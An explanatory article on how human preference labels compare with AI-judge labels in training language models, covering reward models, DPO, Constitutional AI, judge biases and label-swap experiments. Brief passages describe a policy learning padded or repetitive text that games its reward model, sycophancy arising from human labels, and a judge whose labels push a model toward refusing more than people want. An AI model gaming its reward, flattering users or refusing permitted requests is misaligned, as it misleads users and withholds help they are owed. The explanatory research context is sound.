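# How much human preference feedback adds to AI feedback in training language models

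## What are human and AI preference feedback?

In pre-training, developers train a large language model on a vast collection of documents to predict the next word from the words before it. The resulting model has a good deal of knowledge but is a poor assistant. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook by Lambert (2026), gives an example from the pre-trained version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model names George W. Bush and then continues with text about the governor of Florida, a gambling law and the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI built on the same base model, names Bush, gives his dates in office and stops.

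Post-training is all training after a model has learned to predict text, and it is meant to make the model useful and well behaved. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers. Preference training typically follows, in which the model learns from judgments about which of two answers is better. These judgments are easier to collect than example answers, because most people can compare two answers more easily than they can write an ideal one.

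Preference feedback is called human feedback when people make the judgments and AI feedback when a language model does. AI judgments cost far less, so a developer who already has them has reason to ask what human judgments would add.

### One comparison, followed through training

A survey by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), also titled *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, uses an example from PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 people from 75 countries gave feedback on the answers of 21 models. In the example, two models answered a question about who the South African president is. Google's Flan-T5-XXL gave only a name, Jacob Zuma. OpenAI's GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that political positions can change, and advised checking a recent source. The participant preferred GPT-4's answer.

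A preference pair is a prompt with two answers, one labelled better (chosen) and one labelled worse (rejected). The label records which answer was chosen but not why. The participant may have chosen GPT-4's answer for its accuracy, since Zuma left office in 2018, but that answer is also longer and more careful in tone. A chosen answer isn't necessarily correct, because both answers in a pair can be wrong.

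The developer next uses many thousands of such pairs to train a reward model, which gives an answer a score that later training tries to raise. It is usually a language model with its last layer replaced by one that puts out a single number. The link between scores and choices comes from a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B))

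Here r is the score, and the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^−z), turns any number z into a probability. Suppose the Ramaphosa answer scores 2 and the Zuma answer scores 1. The difference is 1, and sigmoid(1) is about 0.73, so the formula predicts that a labeller will pick Ramaphosa about 73 times in 100. A difference of 3 would give about 95 in 100, and equal scores would give an even chance. Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same result as 2 and 1 because the formula uses only the difference between scores, so a single reward score has no fixed meaning.

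Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices more probable under the formula. The loss for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gave to the actual choice. In the example, the loss is 0.31. If the participant had picked Zuma, the loss would have been 1.31, and training would have moved the two scores closer together and eventually made Zuma's the higher one.

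The next step is reinforcement learning. The language model answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm (classically proximal policy optimization, or PPO) updates the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The reward model replaces the human labellers at this stage, but it is reliable only on answers similar to those they saw. Developers therefore subtract a penalty from the reward model's score that grows as the language model drifts from its SFT starting point. A setting called β controls how heavily the drift counts. If the penalty is too weak, the language model can learn to produce bad text that still scores well, often because it is repetitive or padded.

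This sequence became the standard recipe for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) with OpenAI's InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022). About 40 contractors wrote example answers and ranked sets of four to nine model answers to the same prompt. A ranking of nine yields 36 pairwise comparisons. The example answers covered about 13,000 prompts and the rankings about 33,000. The reinforcement learning stage used another 31,000 prompts without human labels.

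### Direct preference optimization

Reinforcement learning of this sort takes a lot of computation because it runs several models and needs new answers throughout training. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced DPO, which avoids reinforcement learning by training the language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model.

The derivation starts from the penalised objective just described, which has a known best solution. The ideal model gives each answer its old probability multiplied by exp(r/β), rescaled so that all the probabilities sum to one. Solving that equation for the reward gives

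r(answer) = β × log(new probability / old probability) + a term that depends only on the prompt

The Bradley-Terry formula depends only on the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the last term cancels. The remaining terms are probabilities that the language model supplies, so the developer can put them directly into the formula and train on the labels.

The DPO loss falls when the chosen answer has gained more probability, relative to the starting model, than the rejected one. Each update raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one, and it gives the most weight to pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues found that a naive version without this weighting could cause the model to degenerate.

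With β at 0.1, a predicted preference of 73 percent requires the chosen answer's probability to rise by a factor of about 22,000 relative to the rejected answer's. If the whole change came from a chosen answer of 300 tokens (the words and word fragments in which models write), the probability of each token would rise by only about 3 percent on average.

DPO matched or beat PPO in the original experiments on summarization and single-turn dialogue. The models in those experiments had at most 6 billion parameters, which is small by present standards. DPO spread quickly among developers of open models from late 2023.

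In both routes, the training procedure does not depend on who supplied the label. The South African pair would enter the loss in the same way if a language model had made the choice, so a researcher can change the share of labels that come from humans and leave everything else alone.

### Where human labels come from

Paid annotators, hired directly or through data vendors, do most of this work for the best-known models. Lambert's textbook chapter *Preference Data* describes a smaller contract, of about $500,000, in which the vendor delivers weekly batches over about six weeks. The buyer expects to discard more of the early batches, while both sides are still settling the instructions. Annotators often rate how strongly they prefer an answer, on a five-point scale with a tie in the middle or an eight-point scale with no tie. Training then commonly uses only which answer they preferred.

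Some prompts need expert annotators, because a person who cannot follow a proof can judge which version reads better but not which is valid. Annotators for mathematics and programming are in such demand that buyers have to book the work weeks ahead.

Users also supply labels during ordinary use. ChatGPT has shown people two answers side by side and asked them to choose, which directly produces a preference pair. A thumbs up or down rates only one answer, so to train on it a developer must either use a method designed for single ratings, such as Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, or assemble pairs afterwards. Some companies train on this feedback, while others only use it to compare models. People also vote on public sites such as Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena), where they compare answers from anonymous models and can declare a tie.

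Labels from all these sources seem to work best when the answers being labeled come from the model being trained or a closely related one, because each model has its own tendencies and faults. Lambert concedes that the evidence for this is poorly documented. If it is true, human labels become less useful with each new version of a model, while a developer can regenerate AI labels overnight.

### Forms of AI feedback

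In *Synthetic Data & Distillation*, another chapter of the textbook, Lambert estimates that a piece of human preference data in 2026 costs about $1 or more, sometimes above $10 per prompt, while a piece of AI feedback costs less than $0.01. His example of a labelling model is GPT-4o, from 2024. A newer model that reasons at length before choosing may cost more per label, but presumably still far less than a person.

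In the simplest form of AI feedback, an LLM judge does the same task as a human rater. The judge is a language model prompted or trained to compare or score answers. It receives a prompt with two answers, A and B, and picks one. Early systems used the probability that the model gave to the letter "A" or "B", but now the judge more often writes out its reasoning before choosing. Some datasets instead contain a score for each answer, and developers build pairs from the scores. With UltraFeedback, a widely used set of AI judgments, developers can pair the top-rated answer to a prompt with a randomly chosen lower-rated one.

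A judge can also work from a written constitution, a list of general principles about what makes an answer better. A rubric is narrower and is usually written for one prompt. In Lambert's example, a museum curator asks for five obscure artifacts for an exhibition. Under the rubric's hard rules, the answer must list exactly five, each from a different culture and period. Its softer principles include using language that arouses curiosity. A judge checks an answer against the items, and the model is trained to raise the resulting score. Items can be weighted, with negative weights for known mistakes, and a language model often writes the rubric too.

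Scoring of this kind needs no preference pairs. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) had an off-the-shelf language model score each answer during reinforcement learning, without a reward model. (RLAIF, reinforcement learning from AI feedback, is the general name for training on AI judgments.) In their experiments, this did better than the usual arrangement, in which AI labels first train a reward model. One possible reason is that a reward model reproduces the judge's scoring imperfectly, and direct scoring avoids those errors.

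In reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, a program checks the answer instead of a person or an AI judge, for instance by comparing a mathematical result with the known one or by running code against tests, and the result of the check is the reward. This method has replaced some preference feedback in mathematics and programming, but as Liu and colleagues point out, it gives no direct signal about helpfulness, safety, tone or style.

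### How Constitutional AI mixed the two

The method that gave RLAIF its name used both human and AI feedback. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, set out to train an assistant that was both helpful and harmless. They kept human judgments for helpfulness and used a language model to judge harm.

The researchers began with a model that had already been trained with human feedback, but only to be helpful. It answered 182,831 prompts designed to draw out harmful replies, about 42,500 of them written by people and the rest by a model. It then criticised and rewrote its own answers four times, each time using a principle picked at random from a list of 16. The researchers fine-tuned a fresh pre-trained model on the rewritten answers, together with ordinary helpful ones.

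The new model wrote two answers to each harmful prompt. A pre-trained language model was then given the conversation, one of 16 principles and the two answers, and the researchers recorded the probability it assigned to each answer. The reward model trained on these probabilities, called soft labels, so a 70 to 30 preference for one answer counted as 0.7 rather than 1. The researchers combined the 182,831 AI comparisons for harmlessness with 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness, making about 57 percent of the dataset AI feedback. They trained a single reward model on all of it, then ran reinforcement learning as usual. At the prices Lambert gives for 2026, the human comparisons would cost at least $135,000, and over $1.3 million at $10 each. The same number of AI labels would cost less than $1,400.

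Crowdworkers who compared the finished models judged the one trained with AI harmlessness labels less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than models trained with human harmlessness labels. This is weaker evidence for AI labels than it appears, because the workers' instructions had changed. When Anthropic collected the human harmlessness labels, it asked workers simply to choose the more harmless answer, which tended to reward evasive refusals. Before the final comparison, it told workers to prefer answers that engaged with the request and explained the objection. The model trained with AI labels was rarely evasive, so some of its lead may come from the new instructions rather than from AI being a better judge of harmlessness, as Bai and colleagues half acknowledge when they discuss the scores.

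### The human contribution, defined

The quantity at issue is a difference:

human contribution = outcome with human and AI feedback − outcome with AI feedback alone

An estimate of how much human feedback adds has to state the outcome measured, because the answer can change with the outcome. The outcome might be accuracy on a test or the rate of harmful answers. Often it is a win rate, the share of comparisons in which judges prefer one model's answer to another's. As a hypothetical example, suppose a model trained on both human and AI feedback wins 54 percent of comparisons with a fixed opponent, and one trained on AI feedback alone wins 51 percent. Human feedback then adds 3 percentage points to the win rate. On a mathematics test, the same two models might tie, or the one trained on AI feedback alone might score higher.

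Several well-known results do not measure how much human feedback adds to AI feedback. Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to the raw GPT-3 of the same size 85 percent of the time, but that figure compares post-training with no post-training, and it includes the effect of example answers as well as preference labels. Lee and colleagues found that training on AI labels performed about as well as training on human labels for summarization and dialogue. That result bears on whether AI labels can replace human labels, but leaves open whether using both would beat AI labels alone, which could happen if people and AI judges make different mistakes.

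The definition also counts only judgments about answers, so it excludes other human contributions. In Constitutional AI, for example, the 16 principles and many of the prompts came from people. A model trained on AI feedback alone may still depend on both.

The direct contribution of human labels is what they add when a developer takes the LLM judge as given. The total contribution also includes what they added earlier by shaping the judge. Constitutional AI shows why the two can differ. In one version of the experiment, the judge reasoned step by step before choosing. The researchers used their helpful assistant as this judge instead of the pre-trained model because it reasoned better in writing. They had trained that assistant with human preference labels, so those labels also influenced the AI feedback on harm.

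## How do human and AI labels differ?

As a rule of thumb, Lambert describes human preference data as noisier but less biased than AI preference data. Noise means random errors, as when a tired annotator clicks the wrong answer. Bias means systematic errors, such as favoring longer answers regardless of quality. Developers can average out noise by collecting more labels, but more labels from the same source don't reduce its bias.

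### Noise and bias in a worked example

Suppose each annotator picks the better of two answers 70 percent of the time, and their errors are independent. A majority of three annotators is then right 78 percent of the time (0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784). The figure rises to 84 percent with five annotators and 87 percent with seven, and it approaches 100 percent as more are added.

Suppose also that an LLM judge is right on 95 percent of ordinary pairs but on only 10 percent of pairs in which the longer answer is worse. If the latter make up 15 percent of all pairs, the judge's average accuracy is 0.85 × 0.95 + 0.15 × 0.10, or 82 percent, close to that of five annotators.

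Repeated sampling does not correct this judge's errors on misleading pairs. If a developer runs the judge five times on each pair and takes the majority answer, that answer is right for nearly all the ordinary pairs but fewer than 1 percent of the misleading ones, because each run has a 90 percent chance of getting a misleading pair wrong. Average accuracy rises to 85 percent, and more runs do not raise it further.

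A reward model also does some averaging, since it learns from many similar pairs. Where labels favour the better answer 70 to 30, the Bradley-Terry formula scores that answer about 0.85 higher. The gap is smaller than it should be, but the ranking is correct. On the misleading pairs, the judge's labels favour the worse answer 90 to 10, so the better answer scores 2.2 lower. More data of the same kind only makes the reward model more likely to learn this wrong ranking.

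Training can then lower the judge's accuracy, which is 0.95 − 0.85s, where s is the share of pairs in which the longer answer is worse. At the start s is 0.15, but padding raises an answer's score, so reinforcement learning produces more padded answers and s grows. The judge is slightly less accurate than one annotator when s reaches 0.3, and less accurate than random guessing when s is above 0.53.

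All of this assumes that people don't share the judge's bias toward longer answers. Suppose instead that each annotator is right on 77 percent of ordinary pairs and 30 percent of misleading ones, which still averages 70 percent. A panel of five is then right 80 percent of the time rather than 84, and no panel can exceed 85 percent, which is also the judge's ceiling. On the misleading pairs, a majority vote of five is right only 16 percent of the time, compared with 30 percent for a single annotator. Lambert's rule therefore depends on annotators making different mistakes.

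### How often people and judges agree

Researchers usually check an AI judge by counting how often it agrees with people. In the first version of the example, two annotators agree on 58 percent of pairs (both are right on 49 percent and both are wrong on 9 percent), while the judge agrees with a single annotator on 63 percent. So a judge can agree with people more often than they agree with each other and still have a serious bias, because the noise in the human labels hides it.

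Three studies measured both kinds of agreement. In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026), crowdworkers and two judges compared 175 pairs of dialogues by how satisfied the user would be. Participants in *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) chose the more persuasive of two arguments. For *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), six annotators each checked 30 answers for a particular violation listed in a rubric.

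| Question | People with each other | Judge with people |
|---|---|---|
| Which dialogue is more satisfying, ties excluded (*Persona-Guided LLM Agents*) | 65% | 76% |
| Which argument is more persuasive (*STATe-of-Thoughts*) | 56% | 72%, against the majority |
| Whether an answer commits a stated violation (*EUDAIMONIA*) | 89% | 87% |

People disagree often on matters of taste and much less when they have an explicit rule. If annotators' errors are independent, two who agree 65 percent of the time would each match a common answer about 78 percent of the time, so a flawless judge would also agree with them about 78 percent of the time. On dialogue, the two AI judges came close to that rate, averaging 76 percent.

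The persuasion figures make the judge look better than it is, since a majority vote is steadier than any one voter. *What Users Cannot See* (2026), a study of emotional support by chatbots, warns that a judge can agree with the average of a group of experts more than the experts agree with one another, without being better than they are. The effect can be large. In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026), the scores of 16 experts had an average correlation of 0.158 with one another, while the judge's scores had a correlation of 0.715 with the experts' mean. By the usual formula for averages, one expert would have a correlation of about 0.34 with the mean of the other 15, and a second panel of 16 would reach about 0.75 with the mean of the first. The judge therefore still agreed with the experts' mean far more than a single expert would, and nearly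 as much as a second panel would.

Human labels aren't always noisy, though. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine annotators' scores for 300 answers had an average correlation of 0.967, so noise in those scores can explain little of any disagreement with the study's two judges. Judge models don't always agree with each other either. In *MindTailor* (2026), pairs of them made the same choice on 82 to 91 percent of items when neither called a tie. In a 2023 study by Zheng and colleagues, the corresponding figure for people was about 81 percent.

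High agreement can also come from easy cues. *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models* (2026) describes how a model that always leans in one direction can match the median human rating by accident, without having learned what drives people's decisions in particular cases. *Beyond Correctness* tests judges on 1,800 pairs of creative writing, matched for correctness, factual accuracy and length. Judges given a plain prompt agreed with the human label only 53.9 percent of the time. Reward models that first wrote out their reasoning reached 81.8 percent, so AI labelling is not inherently this poor. The plain-prompt result still suggests that on ordinary pairs, where one answer is often plainly more correct or longer, agreement overstates how well a judge has learned people's taste.

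### The biases of judges and of people

Zheng and colleagues found that LLM judges favoured the answer in first position, longer answers, and answers from models similar to themselves. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (Xia, Xia and colleagues, 2026) is one of many later papers that cite these findings. The measurements are three years old, and the size of each effect may be quite different in current judges.

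Position bias is the easiest to handle. A developer can show each pair in both orders and discard the cases where the choice changes. Random ordering alone turns position bias into noise, since the better answer comes first half the time. Changing the order doesn't reduce biases based on length or authorship, because those are properties of the answers.

An AI judge's preference for machine-written text is a bias only if that text is no better than the human-written text, which human choices can partly test. In *AI-AI Bias* (2024), research assistants compared human and machine-written texts without knowing which was which. They chose GPT-4's product descriptions 28 percent of the time and left a few pairs undecided. For abstracts of scientific papers, they chose GPT-4's version 167 times and the human version 88 times. An AI judge that prefers machine-written product descriptions therefore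 disagrees with human taste, though it may agree with human taste if it prefers machine-written abstracts.

Some differences are specific to one model. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) estimates how much each feature of an answer changes its chance of being preferred, with length and other features held constant. Fulfilling a potentially sensitive request instead of refusing it raised that chance by about four percentage points less when Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the judge than when people were. Other AI judges were closer to people. A developer using Sonnet's labels would train a model to refuse slightly more often than human annotators wanted, and the overall agreement rate would not show this.

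Human labels have their own biases. *Dissecting Human and LLM Preferences* (Li et al., 2024) compared the preferences of people and 32 language models. People were less sensitive to errors than the strongest models, favoured answers that supported their own views (one source of sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear), and disliked it when a model admitted its limits. GPT-4-Turbo, a leading model at the time, gave more weight to correctness, clarity and harmlessness. *Uncovering Factor Level Preferences to Improve Human-Model Alignment* (2024) reports that language models weigh such factors more like people do when judging text than when writing it, so a model can apparently recognise what people want without producing it.

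Limited expertise is probably the most serious problem with human labels, because it leads annotators to make the same mistakes. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), crowdworkers were generally less likely than experts to notice factual errors and inconsistencies, and they missed more when the answer sounded assertive. A larger panel doesn't help if its members lack the knowledge to spot a false claim, because most of them will accept it.

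Fatigue and haste mainly add noise, which a developer can average out only with enough labels. There is little direct evidence on fatigue, though researchers take precautions against it, such as breaks between batches of questions. Unreliable labels can do considerable damage. *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision* used small language models and people working under time limits to simulate poor supervision. DPO on the resulting comparisons did not improve a model beyond SFT, although SFT on unreliable demonstrations still had some effect.

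### Whose values do the labels reflect?

So far the example has assumed that one answer is better. On questions of religion, politics or taste, there may be no single right label, and an annotator in the minority isn't making an error. Bias then has to mean distance from the judgments of a group that the developer must choose.

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) compared public opinion with the Model Spec, the company's written account of how its models should behave. About 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four answers to each of several prompts on which reasonable people might differ. A reasoning model called the Model Spec Ranker ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec. On average, people agreed with the ranker about 80 percent of the time. Agreement was high on honesty and fairness, and disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content,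 and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

Agreement of 80 percent is substantial for prompts chosen to be contentious, but it doesn't show that a written document can replace human labels. OpenAI had already trained the ranker on data related to human preferences, and acknowledges that this probably influenced how the ranker applied the Spec. Some of the agreement may therefore come from human labels rather than from the document. The sample also included only people who could read English, and an average of 80 percent can hide a group that disagrees much more often.

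A much larger study, *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), found that language models' answers express a narrower range of values than people prefer, a problem that arises before any labeling. The researchers surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each participant saw 20 everyday prompts and chose among four answers. The researchers had prepared three of the answers to express different values, such as traditional or secular values, or a greater emphasis on security or self-expression. People's choices varied widely within every country. The researchers then scored the answers of 21 language models to the same prompts. In English, almost all the models' answers leaned toward secular and self-expression values, a region that covered only 41 percent of people's preference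 scores.

When Zhang and colleagues drew sets of four answers from a model, as developers commonly do to collect labels, 60 to 80 percent of the sets contained no answer with traditional values, or none with survival values. A religious annotator who would have preferred a religious answer cannot record that preference when the set doesn't include one.

The researchers tested how this affects training, using prompts from PRISM, the dataset that supplied the South African example. A judge based on GPT-4o labelled pairs of answers according to one specified value, such as traditional values. With PRISM's original answers, which came from 21 models, fine-tuned models beat their starting versions at close to chance. The researchers then had a single model write four answers together that expressed diverse values. Models trained on those answers beat their starting versions around 70 to 90 percent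 of the time. The same judge labelled the pairs and did the final evaluation in both cases, so the difference came from the answers. The judge could apply a specified value but could not determine how many people hold it. Human choices provide that information if the options differ enough.

Community Alignment, the dataset from this work, contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in the same five countries. At least ten people labelled each of 2,582 prompts. In PRISM, and in the human preference dataset that Anthropic released in 2022, each prompt has one annotator, so a developer can't tell a careless click from a minority view. With ten annotators, a developer can see a six-to-four split and decide how to handle it. Such a split reflects disagreement rather than four mistakes, so taking the majority would overrule the preferences of four people.

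### Can written principles replace observed choices?

Instead of collecting labels, a developer could ask people to write down what they want and give the text to a judge. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) compared the two methods using choices between lotteries, which are gambles with stated prizes and odds. The 267 participants each made 13 choices and then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 received the choices and another received the instructions. Both then predicted the participant's decisions on 13 new lottery pairs.

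Claude was right 74 percent of the time when given the person's past choices, 71 percent when given written instructions, and 65 percent when given no information about the person. The instructions therefore improved accuracy about two thirds as much as the past choices did. Two past choices from the harder questions were enough to match the instructions.

The shortfall came mostly from how participants wrote their instructions. When Claude wrote the instructions from a participant's 13 choices, predictions based on them were right 73 percent of the time, which was statistically indistinguishable from predictions based on the choices themselves. Claude's instructions averaged 1,546 characters, compared with 239 for the participants' own. The result was less clear with GPT-5.4, which did no better with instructions it wrote itself than with the participants' own, but did well with Claude's.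 Participants also had little idea which copy predicted them better. Excluding ties, 56 percent delegated to the better one, which was not significantly above chance.

Ellis and Huang's experiment suggests that written principles can capture most of what people's choices reveal, at least in a narrow domain, but people are not good at writing those principles unaided. A developer who wants to replace thousands of labels with a short list of rules may therefore need to collect some labels first and derive the rules from them. However, choosing between lotteries is far simpler than judging two essays, and Ellis and Huang predicted individuals' choices rather than training a model for many users.

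### Correcting a judge with a small human sample

Developers can also use human labels to measure an AI judge's bias directly. Suppose a judge prefers the longer answer in 70 percent of 100,000 pairs. A developer has people label a random 1,000 of those pairs. On this sample, the judge prefers the longer answer 70 percent of the time and people prefer it 58 percent of the time. The developer subtracts the 12-point difference from the judge's figure for the full set. At Lambert's prices, the sample would cost between $1,000 and $10,000.

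Xia and colleagues apply the same subtraction to training. Their method, debiased DPO, computes

corrected loss = loss on all AI labels − (loss with AI labels − loss with human labels, both on the human sample)

The part in brackets estimates how far the judge's labels distort the loss. If the human-labelled answers came from a different model, each pair also gets a weight that reflects how likely the current model is to produce those answers. The sample must be representative after this weighting, unlike in schemes that send only the hard cases to people.

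The sample of human labels can be small because it only has to measure where the judge and humans disagree. In the error bound that Xia and colleagues derive, the term for human data scales with √(ν/n), where n is the number of human labels and ν is the rate of disagreement, compared with √(1/n) for training on human labels alone. If the judge and humans disagree on 37 percent of pairs, as in the worked example, 1,000 human labels reduce this term about as much as 2,700 would without the judge. However, the theorem assumes that disagreement is rare across pairs in general, which fits poorly with a judge that fails on nine in ten pairs of one kind.

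The experiments are encouraging but test systematic bias less than the paper's title implies. For the main tests, Xia and colleagues simulated a biased judge by flipping 40 percent of human labels at random, which in Lambert's terms is noise. They then restored the correct label on a fifth of the pairs. For single-turn dialogue, GPT-4o-mini compared each model's answers with the dataset's preferred answers. Ordinary DPO on the mixture won 55.3 percent of comparisons, the corrected method won 67.1 percent, and DPO on fully correct labels won 68.0 percent, so the correction closed over 90 percent of the gap.

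A more realistic test used the real errors of a small language model, which supplied the AI labels, while a larger model stood in for people. The correction raised the score from 72.3 to 79.1, closing about 60 percent of the gap to the best possible score of 83.7. No people supplied labels, so the test doesn't show how well human annotators could correct a bias like the one toward length.

The method also uses the human label as the ground truth. In the version of the worked example where annotators share the judge's bias toward longer answers, the judge picks the longer, worse answer on 90 percent of misleading pairs and annotators pick it on 70 percent. A perfect correction would lower the judge's rate only to 70 percent, so training would still reward padding.

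## What happens when AI labels replace human labels?

Experiments that compare human and AI feedback take one of two forms. In a label swap, researchers keep the prompts and answers the same and change only the source of the labels, so a difference between the trained models should come from the labels. In a dataset swap, they compare datasets whose prompts and answers differ too. This is closer to the choice a developer faces when buying data, but one dataset can produce a better model because of its answers rather than its labels.

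### A label swap at Google

In 2023, Lee and colleagues at Google ran the best-known experiment replacing human labels with AI labels. They trained XS, the smallest version of PaLM 2, Google's family of language models at the time, and used L, the largest, to produce the AI labels. L had learned to follow instructions but had not gone through reinforcement learning.

The researchers started from human comparisons that two labs had collected. OpenAI had 92,000 comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts, and Anthropic had over 40,000 comparisons of chatbot answers for helpfulness and over 40,000 for harmlessness. For each task, the researchers trained one reward model on the original human labels and another on PaLM 2 L's labels for the same pairs. They then used each reward model to train a copy of XS. Human raters ranked the resulting answers without ties.

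| Human raters' choices | Summaries | Helpful dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| AI-label model over SFT | 71% (59%) | 63% (61%) |
| Human-label model over SFT | 73% (61%) | 64% (61%) |
| AI-label model over human-label model | 50% (47%) | 52% (50%) |

The figures in brackets are estimates for answers of equal length. Raters tend to favour longer answers, and summaries from both trained models averaged about 160 characters, compared with 132 for the SFT model. Adjusting for length removes more than half of the gain over SFT on summaries, but it leaves the two label sources about equal.

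For harmlessness, raters judged each answer separately and found 88 percent of the AI-label model's answers harmless, 76 percent of the human-label model's, and 64 percent of the SFT model's. Noise in the human labels may partly explain why the human-label model did worse than the AI-label model. A reward model trained on human harmlessness labels correctly predicted new human labels only 72 percent of the time, compared with 79 percent for summaries and 76 percent for helpfulness.

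On all three tasks, the reward models trained on AI labels predicted human labels less accurately than those trained on human labels. Their accuracy was 74 percent for summaries, 68 percent for helpfulness and 70 percent for harmlessness. But the language models trained with them did as well as those trained with the human-label reward models, or better. A reward model's agreement with human labels is therefore a poor guide to the quality of the language model trained with it.

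The two setups differed in more than the source of their labels. Each AI label carried more information because it was a probability, while each human label was a single choice. For summaries, the two reward models also started from different versions of XS. Each setup relied a little on the other kind of feedback too, because the researchers chose the labelling prompts by checking which ones agreed best with human labels, and they used a language model to help pick the final version of every trained model.

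The result also depends on how a developer uses the AI judge. When XS scored responses directly, replacing the reward model, the trained model beat the SFT model 74 percent of the time on summaries and 66 percent on dialogue, both slightly above the figures for human labels.

It is less clear how good the AI labels had to be. On summaries, PaLM 2 L agreed with human labels 78 percent of the time and PaLM 2 XS 63 percent, yet replacing L with XS as the labeller lowered the win rate over SFT only from 71 to 68 percent. In another test, Lee and colleagues gave L two prompts, which produced labels with 76 and 78 percent agreement. The models trained on those labels beat SFT 63 and 67 percent of the time. The win rates therefore differed slightly more in the second test, even though agreement differed much less. Chance differences between training runs could explain this, since each test compared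 only two models.

### Using both kinds of label

Lee and colleagues also trained a reward model for summaries on human and AI labels together. The resulting model beat SFT 71 percent of the time, compared with 74 percent for the model trained on human labels alone. When raters compared the two models directly, they chose the one trained on combined labels 48 percent of the time. Neither difference was statistically significant.

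The researchers asked whether AI labels add anything to human ones. To measure what human labels add to AI ones, we have to compare the combined model with the one trained on AI labels alone. The AI-only model had beaten SFT 71 percent of the time in the main experiment, the same rate as the combined model, so adding human labels did not raise the win rate.

That zero is imprecise because the two 71s came from different comparisons. The human-label result appears in both, at 73 percent in one and 74 in the other, but after the adjustment for length it is 61 percent in one and 67 in the other. If the same result can shift by six points, the data can't rule out that adding human labels helped or hurt by several points. The experiment also tried only one simple way of combining the labels.

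### How many ratings does a small difference take?

Lee and colleagues describe the models trained with AI labels and those trained with human labels as equally preferred because the win rates did not differ significantly from 50 percent. A small study will usually miss a small difference, so this result does not show that the models are equally preferred.

Suppose one model would really win 52 percent of comparisons with the other. Each comparison is a win or a loss, so an observed win rate from n independent comparisons has a standard error of about 0.5/√n. Under the usual 5 percent threshold, a result counts as significant when it lies at least 1.96 standard errors from 50 percent. For an 80 percent chance of getting such a result, the true win rate has to lie another 0.84 standard errors out, which makes 2.8 in total. The study therefore needs

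2.8 × 0.5/√n = 0.02

so √n = 70 and n = 4,900.

Three people rated each of the study's roughly 2,000 instances, which consisted of a prompt and answers from several models. If all 2,000 had been used for a single comparison, the smallest difference the study could reliably detect would have been 3.1 points. If they had been split equally among the three tasks, it would have been 5.4 points for each task. Having three raters per instance helps somewhat, but three ratings of one pair carry less information than one rating each of three different pairs.

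With about 670 prompts per task, the 95 percent margin of error is about four points, so the 50 percent result on summaries is compatible with a true win rate for human labels of 46 to 54 percent. The experiment rules out a large advantage for human labels in this setting, such as a 60 percent win rate.

Comparing two models through a third takes even more data. To distinguish a 71 percent win rate over SFT from a 73 percent one, a study would need about 7,900 comparisons for each model, if the two sets of comparisons were independent. The harmlessness result is much more secure, because about 160 answers from each model would be enough to distinguish 76 percent from 88 percent.

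These calculations account only for variation from the sampling of prompts. A second training run with the same labels would produce a slightly different model, and collecting more ratings of the first model would not show how much the two differ.

### When the judge is stronger than the teacher

If the SFT model is weak, labels from almost any sensible source may improve it by a similar amount, so a tie between human and AI labels is weaker evidence that the two are equally good. *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (Sharma, Keh et al., 2024) examines how much of the gain from AI feedback comes from starting with a weak model.

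Many open datasets of the time contained example answers from GPT-3.5 but preference labels from the stronger GPT-4. The researchers took about 46,000 prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of ChatGPT conversations, and varied which model wrote the example answers. In the standard recipe, a base model learned from example answers to 10 percent of the prompts, then from GPT-4's preferences on the rest, using DPO. The alternative used only SFT, training the base model on example answers to every prompt. GPT-4 then compared each trained model's answers to 805 instructions with an older OpenAI model's answers.

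When GPT-3.5 wrote the answers used for SFT, adding GPT-4's feedback improved nearly every base model, in some cases by more than 10 percentage points. But SFT alone on GPT-4's answers did as well or better. For Mistral 7B, GPT-4's feedback added about 14 points to SFT on GPT-3.5's answers, while switching to GPT-4's answers added about 20. When GPT-4 both wrote the answers and gave the feedback, the feedback added little or nothing beyond SFT. The researchers found the same pattern when they used Claude instead of GPT-4.

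They suggest this happens because preference labels can't reward an answer that the student never writes. Suppose a prompt has 100 possible answers, ranked from worst to best. The teacher's answers cluster around the 80th and the student's around the 40th. Preference labels on pairs of the student's answers push the student towards its better ones, but imitating the teacher improves the student more, even though the teacher's answers aren't perfect.

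In the abstract, Sharma and colleagues attribute the gains from AI feedback "virtually entirely" to the gap between teacher and judge, but elsewhere in the paper they say "partly". "Partly" fits the evidence better. The gains varied a good deal with the base model, and GPT-4 was grading models trained to imitate it, so any bias towards its own style would help the SFT models. The models trained on feedback also had an advantage, because the same judge provided their feedback and graded them.

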